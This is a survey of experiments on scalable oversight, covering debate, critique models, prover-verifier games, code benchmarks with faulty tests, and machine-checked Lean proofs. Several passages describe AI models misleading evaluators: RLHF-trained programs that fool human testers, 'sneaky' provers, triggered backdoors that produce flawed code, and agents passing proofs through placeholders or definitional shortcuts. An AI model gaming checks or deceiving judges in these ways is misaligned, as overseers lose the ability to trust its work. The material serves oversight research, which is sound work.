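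When a model is usually right, a judge who always accepts its answers is also hard to beat. If the model is right 92 per cent of the time, so is that judge, and a protocol can add at most eight percentage points. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol did better than judges who only heard a modern frontier model argue for the answer it preferred. Experimenters can leave more room for improvement by assigning the model a wrong answer half the time, as they do in debate and consultancy. This is a useful test of whether a judge can resist a persuasive falsehood, but it no longer tests whether oversight improves on the answers the model would normally give.

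Recent models are also poor substitutes for non-expert judges. On the questions that Carro and colleagues wrote, which people usually got wrong before a debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 85 per cent of the time before reading any debate. Debate then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90 per cent, while Sonnet 4's fell to 79, a drop that could be due to chance. Although the questions were new, the models already knew the subjects. An older or smaller model would know less but might not follow the arguments. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, an account of a similar project on computer code, describes the ideal model judge as behaving like a smart person who knows nothing about the subject, and calls this hard to achieve.

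A model may even have seen the answers in training. Bowman and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their assistant had in effect been trained on the task. Xu and colleagues warn that GPT-5-mini may have seen their questions in training, since most came from public datasets. A model that has memorised which option is right can score like an expert but may be unable to explain why it is right. As a debater it might defend the truth badly, and an experimenter could mistake its lack of understanding for a weakness of debate.

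### Solutions with marked errors

Even with newer questions, a judge in a multiple-choice experiment can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason and still be counted as correct. If debate becomes less reliable on harder questions, experimenters cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether judges failed to follow sound arguments or debaters started using bad ones.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, science, mathematics, computer code, law and Lojban. Experts marked any errors in the solutions. A judge has to say whether a solution is sound and, if it isn't, identify the error. The experimenter can then compare the judge's explanation with the expert's.

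For GPQA Diamond Plus, experts wrote a flawed solution to each Diamond question to go with a correct one, so they knew where the flaw was. The medical solutions contain mistakes that models actually made on exam questions chosen to induce errors. For CELS, which consists of three smaller sets on law, surgery and Lojban, experts judged every sentence of solutions written by models.

Recchia and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The table gives the share of errors that the best model for each dataset correctly identified. Another model judged whether the tested model's description of an error matched the expert's.

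| Dataset | Best model | Comparison | Who or what provided the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 80% | 34% | One clinician |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 69% | 79% | o3, after seeing the correct solution too |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics) | 87% | 91% | o3, after seeing the correct solution too |
| CELS Surgery | 82% | 85% | Three clinicians, majority vote |
| CELS Lojban | 87% | 87% | One expert |

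In medicine, the single clinician did so much worse than the best model that one person could not act as the expert in a sandwiching experiment. The ground truth is more reliable than this clinician's score suggests, because it is based on the views of several clinicians. In surgery, three clinicians voting together did about as well as the best model. Panels may keep a testbed useful for somewhat longer, but a panel of three costs three times as much as one clinician.

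The comparison for GPQA Diamond Plus measures o3's agreement with an expert, not human ability. Even with the correct solution to compare against, o3 agreed with the expert about the first error only 79 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreements are probably o3's mistakes, but others reflect real uncertainty about where an argument first goes wrong. The method replaces doubt about the right answer with this doubt about where the mistake is. For example, if one step is careless and the next draws a false conclusion from it, two competent readers may mark different steps.

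Judging whether a GPQA solution was sound was also difficult. Recchia and colleagues scored this with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted solutions that are sound with the share of sound solutions that are accepted. The best model scored 0.80. Half of the solutions are sound, so a judge who accepted every one would score 0.67.

GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. An experiment that recorded only verdicts would not have shown this difference. It matters especially for critique, where a model that correctly rejects a solution but blames the wrong step could persuade a judge to distrust sound reasoning.

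Some of these datasets suit sandwiching with a weak model as judge, because models differ enough in how well they perform on them. On several, Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest model tested, another model was clearly better, and the best model or the experts were better still. Researchers could therefore use Llama as the judge, the second model as the one being supervised, and whichever is best as the expert, even where the strongest models outperform the human experts. But these experiments would test supervision only on errors that experts planted or that models made by accident. Recchia and colleagues warn that a model trained to deceive, or to win debates, may make other kinds of errors.

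## Finding errors in computer code

A computer can find many of the errors in a program by running it, whereas an expert has to read a solution to a science question line by line to mark its errors. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the correct output, so a good set of tests can label thousands of programs as right or wrong without anyone reading them.

Code suits oversight research in other ways too. Many people write it for a living, so experimenters can hire experts. A critic can usually point to the lines where an error occurs, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) adds that reviewers can settle fairly objectively whether a reported bug is real. The paper came from OpenAI, which planned to build AI systems that do alignment research, and such systems would probably write a lot of code. Writing software is also already one of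 the main uses of language models, so results on code need less extrapolation than results on short stories.

The widest expertise gap would be between a model and somebody who cannot program. The New York University group tried this in two small pilots in 2024, in which non-programmers judged which of two outputs a function would produce. The models argued poorly for wrong answers. One model, assigned to defend the claim that a sentence in the text "Hello world" begins with the word "I", called the function's logic abstract and metaphorical. On harder problems, both sides made too many mistakes. The group dropped the design because judges saw through dishonest advisers too easily. Other researchers have used programmers as judges, and Kenton and colleagues used weaker models for their coding questions.

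### What a test can establish

A program that passes a set of tests may still fail on an input that nobody thought to test. A correct program may also fail a test because the test is faulty, or because the instructions can be read two ways and the test accepts only one.

These problems are common even in popular benchmarks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python programming tasks, with an average of between five and six tests each. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal audited it for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) and flagged 646 tasks, or 57 per cent. The instructions were ambiguous in 552 cases, the tests crashed or required something impossible in 358, and the tests were so weak that a trivial program could pass in 243. Language models did most of the flagging, so these counts are approximate, but the audit independently found nine of ten faults that users had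 already reported publicly.

In one task, the program had to list the dates in a range, including the first and last days. From 1 to 10 January is ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Another test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows. In both cases, the debaters wrote sensible programs and the judge accepted them, but the answer key counted the judge as wrong.

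If such errors were random, they would mainly make experiments larger. Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's verdicts. A judge whose true accuracy is *a* then has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

so any difference between two protocols shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, a real improvement of ten points looks like eight, and detecting it takes roughly 1.6 times as many judgements. With 20 per cent wrong, it looks like six and takes nearly three times as many.

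In a debate, scoring errors caused by faulty tests are probably not random. A debater may truthfully argue that a program follows the instructions when the tests wrongly fail it. A judge who is persuaded is then marked wrong, so better arguments can lower the judge's measured accuracy. A critic can also win by correctly predicting that a good program will fail a bad test.

This may have happened in an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, published in February 2026. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program, and the weaker GPT-5-nano, acting as judge, could accept both, one or neither. The tasks came from a version of BigCodeBench that the researchers had partly repaired. The judge accepted 30 per cent of the wrong programs when it saw only the programs, 39 per cent after two separate consultancies, and 90 per cent after a debate. Across all 16 combinations of task, models and format,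 debate did worse than consultancy in 11 and better in one.

Elasky and Nakasako first blamed the judge, which seemed to conclude from a lively argument that at least one side must be right. In the later paper, written with Goyal, they instead traced the problem to faulty tests and instructions. Faulty tests cannot be the whole explanation, because half of the 16 combinations used ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles with exact answers, and debate must have lost in at least three of those. The coding tasks were also less informative because both GPT-5-mini programs were correct in 82 per cent of rounds, which left few wrong answers to find.

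### Planting bugs

An experimenter who plants an error in a program knows what is wrong with it without relying on tests. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that a critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes lines of a program and comments on what is wrong with them. OpenAI had already tried critiques of text summaries in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

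The planted bugs made the critiques easier to rank. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they disagreed much less often when they had a description of a specific bug to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests.

McAleese and colleagues then compared critics and human reviewers on programs with planted bugs and on programs with bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and a human reviewer had already caught. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

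| | Planted bugs | ChatGPT's own bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Where the errors came from | Contractors edited working answers | ChatGPT made them and a reviewer caught them |
| Difficulty for people | Harder to find, and more severe on average | Easier to find |
| How often raters preferred a model's critique to a person's | More than 80% | 63% |

The models also caught far more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. But CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, so this set favoured it. It had also learned to pass over some kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. The result for ChatGPT's own bugs is a better guide to CriticGPT's usefulness, but that set is biased too, because it leaves out the errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones oversight methods are most needed for.

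CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. It did this less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people working alone, and McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". People who edited CriticGPT's comments reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than people working alone. Raters preferred these joint critiques to those of people working alone in 60 per cent of cases. But OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that reviewers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about invented bugs.

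A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs and invents more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + w × number of passages quoted

where a larger *w* favours longer critiques. They did not know which setting would lead to the best training data. An experiment that counts only the bugs caught will favour a critic that complains about everything, so a testbed should also include sound programs. Both of McAleese and colleagues' main test sets consisted of faulty ones, so they cannot show how often a critique would persuade a reviewer to reject good code.

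Another experiment is closer to this, although most of its material was not code. CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. In 24 per cent of the cases where it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of answers first rated flawless. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

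McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques made people's verdicts more accurate. Reviewers saw two solutions to a difficult programming competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspected that the critic was too weak for the task. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each problem, but the critic got only one attempt at finding the flaw. The task was hard for people, though, and the researchers expected this kind of testbed to become more useful as critics improved.

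### Errors that training produces

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the errors that a model learns to make when its training rewards it for satisfying reviewers. They used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot, they found that people checking a program usually wrote only two or three simple tests. They had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded a small model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with a person's verdict almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

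Ten students with experience in Python then judged programs written before and after this training. They had up to ten minutes for each program and could run it on any input. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after training, although the share that was correct had barely changed. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. On problems where both versions of the model were wrong, they accepted 29.6 per cent of the earlier programs and 47.9 per cent of the later ones.

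Carelessness does not explain this, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The later programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely more on testing. Wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27 per cent of the official tests but all of the student's. The earlier model's program passed 58 per cent of the official tests but failed the student's first test.

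Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the training set-up may account for much of the study's findings. Their strongest evidence concerns the study's QuALITY experiment, where the model saw only a small part of each story during training. When they corrected this and other problems, training made the model more accurate. In the programming experiment, the set-up cut off the problem description in about 30 per cent of cases. They did not rerun that experiment and would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off descriptions explained most of its result. Wen and colleagues, who ran the original study, replied that common training software also cuts off long texts.

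The programming result therefore seems sounder than the one on QuALITY, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, not for answers people had approved. The result shows that a model can learn to produce errors that reviewers' usual checks miss, but not how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. When they rewarded fully correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

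Wen and colleagues also found direct evidence that artificial errors can be a poor substitute for natural ones. Other researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions, and a detector that reads a model's internal activity could recognise those programs almost perfectly. The same kind of detector did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' model, so testing it only on the deliberate flaws would have greatly overstated its reliability.

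### Choosing tasks for proposer-critic debate

For their May 2026 study, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for difficult tasks with reliable labels and found that most benchmarks failed one requirement or the other. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same project, lists the benchmarks they rejected. BigCodeBench and APPS had too many wrong labels. On HumanEval+, the original ARC-AGI and two sets of logic puzzles, the models already scored close to the maximum the labels allowed. The wrong labels in APPS also matter for Wen and colleagues' study, because some verdicts they counted as human errors may have been right. But wrong labels would affect the figures both before and after training, so they are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

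The researchers chose two benchmarks. They used 976 problems from CodeContests+, a set of programming competition problems with extra tests that a language model generated to catch more wrong programs. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. An answer is right only if every cell matches. These puzzles are not code, but they also have exact answers. The judge can see the whole problem and proposed solution, so any gap between judge and debater is a gap in capability.

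In proposer-critic debate, the protocol they tested, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is another copy of the same model, reads it and says whether it agrees. Neither is assigned a side. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy used for comparison, the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic. It normally believes what it is arguing, unlike a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

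The main measure was macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones. Plain accuracy can make a useless judge look good. In the Claude Opus consultancies, for example, 60.8 per cent of solutions were correct, so a judge that accepted every solution would have had 60.8 per cent accuracy. Its F1 score would have been 0.76 for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones, giving a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

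The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how many points higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy (a point is 0.01). The last column shows how often the judge worked through the solution itself instead of just summarising what it had read. The researchers estimated this from a sample of transcripts where the judge's verdict was right.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate | Judge checks the solution: consultancy → debate |
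|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

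Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, mainly by giving the judge specific reasons to reject wrong solutions, such as an input on which the program fails. In the other two, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later speeches added nothing measurable. A second consultant with its own solution did not produce the same benefit in the two pairings where the researchers tried it.

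Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

### How large the benefit is

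The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer and look for its own counterexamples. Some judges then invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. Simpler instructions raised the consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.77 and left the debate score almost unchanged, which halved the gain to 7.3 points. The researchers consider this lower figure more reliable. They did not repeat the puzzle pairings with simpler instructions, so those gains may be inflated too.

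A stronger judge reduced the gain further because it needed less help. With Qwen3.5-122B in every role, the gain was 3.3 points with the original instructions and 1.9 points with the simpler ones, which was no longer statistically significant.

Julian Michael, who led the New York University study of debates about hidden stories, raised two objections in a comment on the post. One was that macro-F1 can reward a judge just for giving a more even mix of verdicts. Elasky and Nakasako replied with other measures. Plain accuracy rose by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing and by about 11 for each of the puzzle pairings, so the benefit does not depend on the choice of measure.

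Michael also objected that a critic free to agree is more like an extra stage of grading than a debater. This is a serious limitation because the experiment tests whether a judge can use an honest second opinion, whereas oversight methods must also work when a model is trying to mislead. There are signs that the judges would be vulnerable to a misleading critic. On the coding problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since critics make most of their mistakes on hard problems. But the researchers suspect that judges often just approve the critic's verdict, even when told to check it. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, and a judge that always copied the critic would match its score exactly.

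### Testing a pairing in advance

Solve rates are also a poor basis for choosing a judge and a debater. On the coding problems, the larger Qwen debater's solve rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than its judge's, and the gpt-oss debater's was 8.7 points higher than its judge's. Debate helped the larger Qwen pairing a lot but hardly helped the gpt-oss pairing. The smaller Qwen pairing had a wider gap of 13.2 points and gained nothing.

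Before running full debates, an experimenter should have the critic and the judge independently label the same sample of solutions right or wrong. The difference between their scores is roughly what the judge could gain by copying the critic. If it is close to zero, the pairing is unlikely to show a benefit, and the experimenter should change the models or the task. Even with nearly a thousand problems, the study could reliably detect only gains of at least about 3.3 points for gpt-oss and 4.6 for the smaller Qwen pairing, so a small advantage for the critic would be hard to detect.

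Researchers should first check a sample of the labels, particularly where two capable models both disagree with the answer key. A few dozen trial debates can then show whether the judge checks the critic's claims. These should include cases where the critic is wrong, because when the critic is right, a judge who copies the critic reaches the same verdict as one who checks.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal call their two conditions a hypothesis, and they based it on the same five pairings it explains. Because both conditions failed together, we can't tell from the results which matters more. A fairer test would be to predict the outcomes for new pairings before running the debates.

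### Larger projects

Most of these experiments used short, self-contained programs. The ones CriticGPT reviewed were usually a few hundred tokens long, and their errors could be pointed out in one place. An error in a larger project may involve several files that each look fine alone. OpenAI later wrote on its alignment blog that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. The company's newer reviewer can look through all of a project's files and run the code. The talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* adds that the reviewer must work equally well on code from people and from AI agents, because agents write more and more of it.

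Real repositories make a testbed much more realistic, but they have no complete answer key. Developers can confirm that a reported bug is real, but nobody knows how many others the reviewer missed. An experimenter could plant bugs, but this brings back the problem of artificial errors. Another option is to use old versions of a project whose bugs developers have since fixed, but then the answer key includes only bugs that somebody eventually found.

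### When the user cannot say what they want

A competition problem states exactly what the program must do, but someone who asks a model for a website usually doesn't, so the result may have no bugs and still not be what the user wanted. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (February 2026) separates the user's difficulty in checking the finished work from the difficulty in stating in advance what it should be.

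The method divides a project into a tree of smaller decisions, and the user answers questions about each in turn. Users answer most questions by choosing or ranking options, but they can also say that they don't know or don't care. The model uses each answer to revise the remaining questions, then writes a requirements document. The researchers score this document instead of the finished website because the document is easier to assess and programming errors do not affect the score.

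The ground truth comes from requirements documents that language models wrote for real websites. These documents represent the users' hidden wishes in 37 test cases. The score is the share of these requirements that the new document meets.

| Model writing the document | No questions to the user | Ordinary conversation | Step-by-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
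| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's main claim, a 54 per cent improvement, comes from comparing the last two figures for Gemini. Ordinary conversation was an easy baseline for Gemini, which did better without asking anything. Compared with the better of the two alternatives, the method added 17 points for GPT-5, nine for Gemini and only two for Claude.

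Language models also played both the non-expert user and the expert scorer in these tests. The researchers compared the simulated users with real ones, but the simulation still makes the task easier. A simulated user has the full list of requirements and only has to reveal it when asked. Real users often have not decided what they want, and may change their minds when they see the options. The testbed measures how well a model draws out existing wishes, which is only part of the help people need when they cannot specify a project themselves.

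## Mathematics, from school problems to machine-checked proofs

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, and a judge can check a solution one step at a time. A debate can therefore narrow a dispute until little is left to check. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The liar says nine and the honest debater says eight. They move on to the primes up to 10, where the liar claims five instead of four, and then to the primes between 5 and 10, where the liar claims two instead of one. The judge then just has to see that 7 is the only prime in that range. If the liar replies that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the claim becomes true, but the liar has now counted 5 twice.

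Barnes and colleagues avoided formal mathematics because they thought debate would probably work there anyway. That reason is strongest where every step follows fixed rules. But most mathematics, from homework to research papers, is written in ordinary language and skips steps that readers have to fill in. Both judges and answer keys can easily be wrong about such solutions.

### Right answers with wrong steps

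One of the school problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concerns a man who burns five pieces of firewood a day from 1 November to 28 February. Each tree gives 75 pieces, and the question is how many trees he must cut down. Here is an invented solution:

1. November has 30 days, December 31, January 30 and February 28, which makes 119 days.
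2. At five pieces a day, he burns 595 pieces.
3. 595 ÷ 75 is about 7.9, so he needs 8 trees.

The answer is right, but January has 31 days. He really burns 600 pieces, which is exactly eight trees, and rounding up hides the mistake. An answer key that lists only final answers counts this solution as correct. It also marks a judge wrong for rejecting the solution, and training with this key rewards a model for miscounting the days.

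*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a model to grade solutions. One grader learned only from whether each solution's final answer matched the key. The other learned from people who marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. The problems came from MATH and were much harder than the firewood problem. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They mostly saw solutions that the current grader rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since the grader must have missed a mistake in each.

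To test the graders, the researchers had a model write many solutions to each problem and let each grader pick the best. The grader trained on steps scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was right. On 500 MATH problems, the solution it picked had the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for the grader trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for choosing the most common answer.

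These two graders were trained on different solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller graders on identical solutions, using the large step-by-step grader in place of human labellers. Step labels worked best, but a single verdict from the large grader on each whole solution also worked better than the answer key. They attribute this to solutions that match the answer key despite bad reasoning, which the large grader can reject.

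The study shows how useful good step labels are, but not whether a supervisor could produce them unaided. The labellers were given the correct final answer to every problem because this sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings.

### Solutions that a weaker judge can check

Kirchner and colleagues tried to train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker judge can check. Their method is a game between a prover, which writes solutions to school problems, and a much smaller verifier, which scores how convincing they are. The prover should write correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role, and in both roles it should get the verifier to accept them. Ideally, the verifier would accept everything from the helpful prover and reject every incorrect solution that any model of the prover's type could write.

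Each round begins by training a fresh verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions by the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier on a separate set of problems. In the most successful version, a solution that the verifier scores below average gets a fixed penalty. A solution that scores above average earns its score if it matches the prover's assigned role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and loses that amount if it doesn't. The round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the next verifier learns from both.

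Newly trained sneaky provers needed more training to fool later verifiers. Training worked when the verifier's pretraining had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

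The researchers also tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were easier for people to check. Seventy-five people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution and no scratch paper or calculator. When training rewarded only correct final answers, the model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. People judged solutions from the helpful prover, which was trained in the prover-verifier game, about as accurately as those from the original model, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax".

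The evidence that the sneaky prover learned to fool people is weaker. Their accuracy in judging its solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or tiredness may have affected it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

The small verifier had a real capability gap to overcome, but people were limited largely by time, like the readers who had five minutes for a long story. Most adults can check school arithmetic if they have long enough. The scoring was also flawed, because the researchers asked people to judge the whole solution but counted it as correct if the final answer was right. Anyone who rejected a solution over a slip like the one about January would have been scored as wrong.

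Kenton and colleagues also used school mathematics to compare oversight methods, but such problems are now too easy for leading models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that only the hardest benchmarks with automatically checkable answers were still unsaturated by May 2026.

### Proofs that a computer can check

By then models were proving new theorems, and an answer key can't be used to grade a proof, because a proof has no final answer to compare. But a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular language for this among mathematicians. Formal proofs used to be extremely slow to write. One for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest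 way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of work in total. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had run the code successfully, and several independently written programs had checked the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed and that one of these programs took about 28 minutes.

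Checking a formal proof therefore needs no debate, critique or other oversight method. The computer examines every step, so nobody has to know where a flaw might be, and a liar cannot hide one false step in a long argument. A judge who knows no mathematics can rely on the result as much as an expert can.

Proof-checking software can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs in Lean's own checker and in others. Breitner responded with a new checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the communities used it on the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

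A more ordinary way to cheat is to use a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 apparently successful proofs for this reason. The placeholder shows up in a list of everything a proof assumes. Sutherland's list for the Riemann hypothesis contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Checking what the proof is about

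A computer cannot tell whether the formal statement of a theorem means what its author intended. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The Lean version covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. It is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

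People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof may pass every check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof of the intended result, because of a shortcut in a definition.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities could rely on a carefully vetted statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Experts had checked its wording, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement exactly.

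Other theorems are much harder to check in this way. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

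*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) calls matching the formal statement to the intended mathematics a second bottleneck, now that producing valid Lean code is becoming easier. Checking this match could make a good testbed for oversight. An experimenter could take vetted statements, remove a condition or change a definition in half of them, and ask people who know little Lean whether each one matches its English version. A critic could help by giving a case where the two differ, such as a = b = c = 0. The experimenter would know the right answers, and mathematicians already need to do this work.

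### Formal proofs as a hidden answer key

People still read most proofs in ordinary language, and AI-written ones can contain simple mistakes. A sign error led to the retraction of three of the OpenAI papers that came without Lean code. To study how people or models judge such proofs, an experimenter can find the errors using a formal version that the judge doesn't see.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to label individual steps. A model writes each step of a proof twice, once in prose and once in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version works, so any errors are the model's own and not planted. Lean then runs the formal version. Steps before the first failure are labelled correct, and the failing step and all later ones incorrect. In the firewood solution, all three steps would be labelled incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues' labellers would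 have stopped at the first. A second model discards proofs that seem to fail only because of how the Lean code is written.

This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human labelling. The researchers used most of them to train small models as judges, which saw only the prose, and kept 200 for testing, half of them correct. As in *FindTheFlaws*, a judge must locate the error as well as notice it, so a proof counts as judged correctly only if the judge labels every step correctly.

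The researchers also used *IMO-GradingBench*, a set of olympiad-level proofs that people have graded. The judge only had to say whether each of these proofs was fully correct, and guessing would score 50 per cent on the measure used.

| Judge | Every step labelled correctly | Proofs graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model, before training | 48.2% | 53.8% |
| Same model, trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels | 60.3% | 57.0% |
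| Same model, trained on Lean labels | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| Four commercial models, without extra training | 71.7–80.3% | 80.7–85.4% |

The small model outperformed one of the commercial models on the first test and came close to another, but it remained far behind all four on the proofs that people had graded. It clearly learned some mathematics from training on Lean labels, but part of its success on the first test may come from learning what tends to fail in Lean.

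The labels are much more reliable when they mark a step as sound than when they mark it as unsound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that Claude disputed most often, but in the two largest categories that remained, it had still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound.

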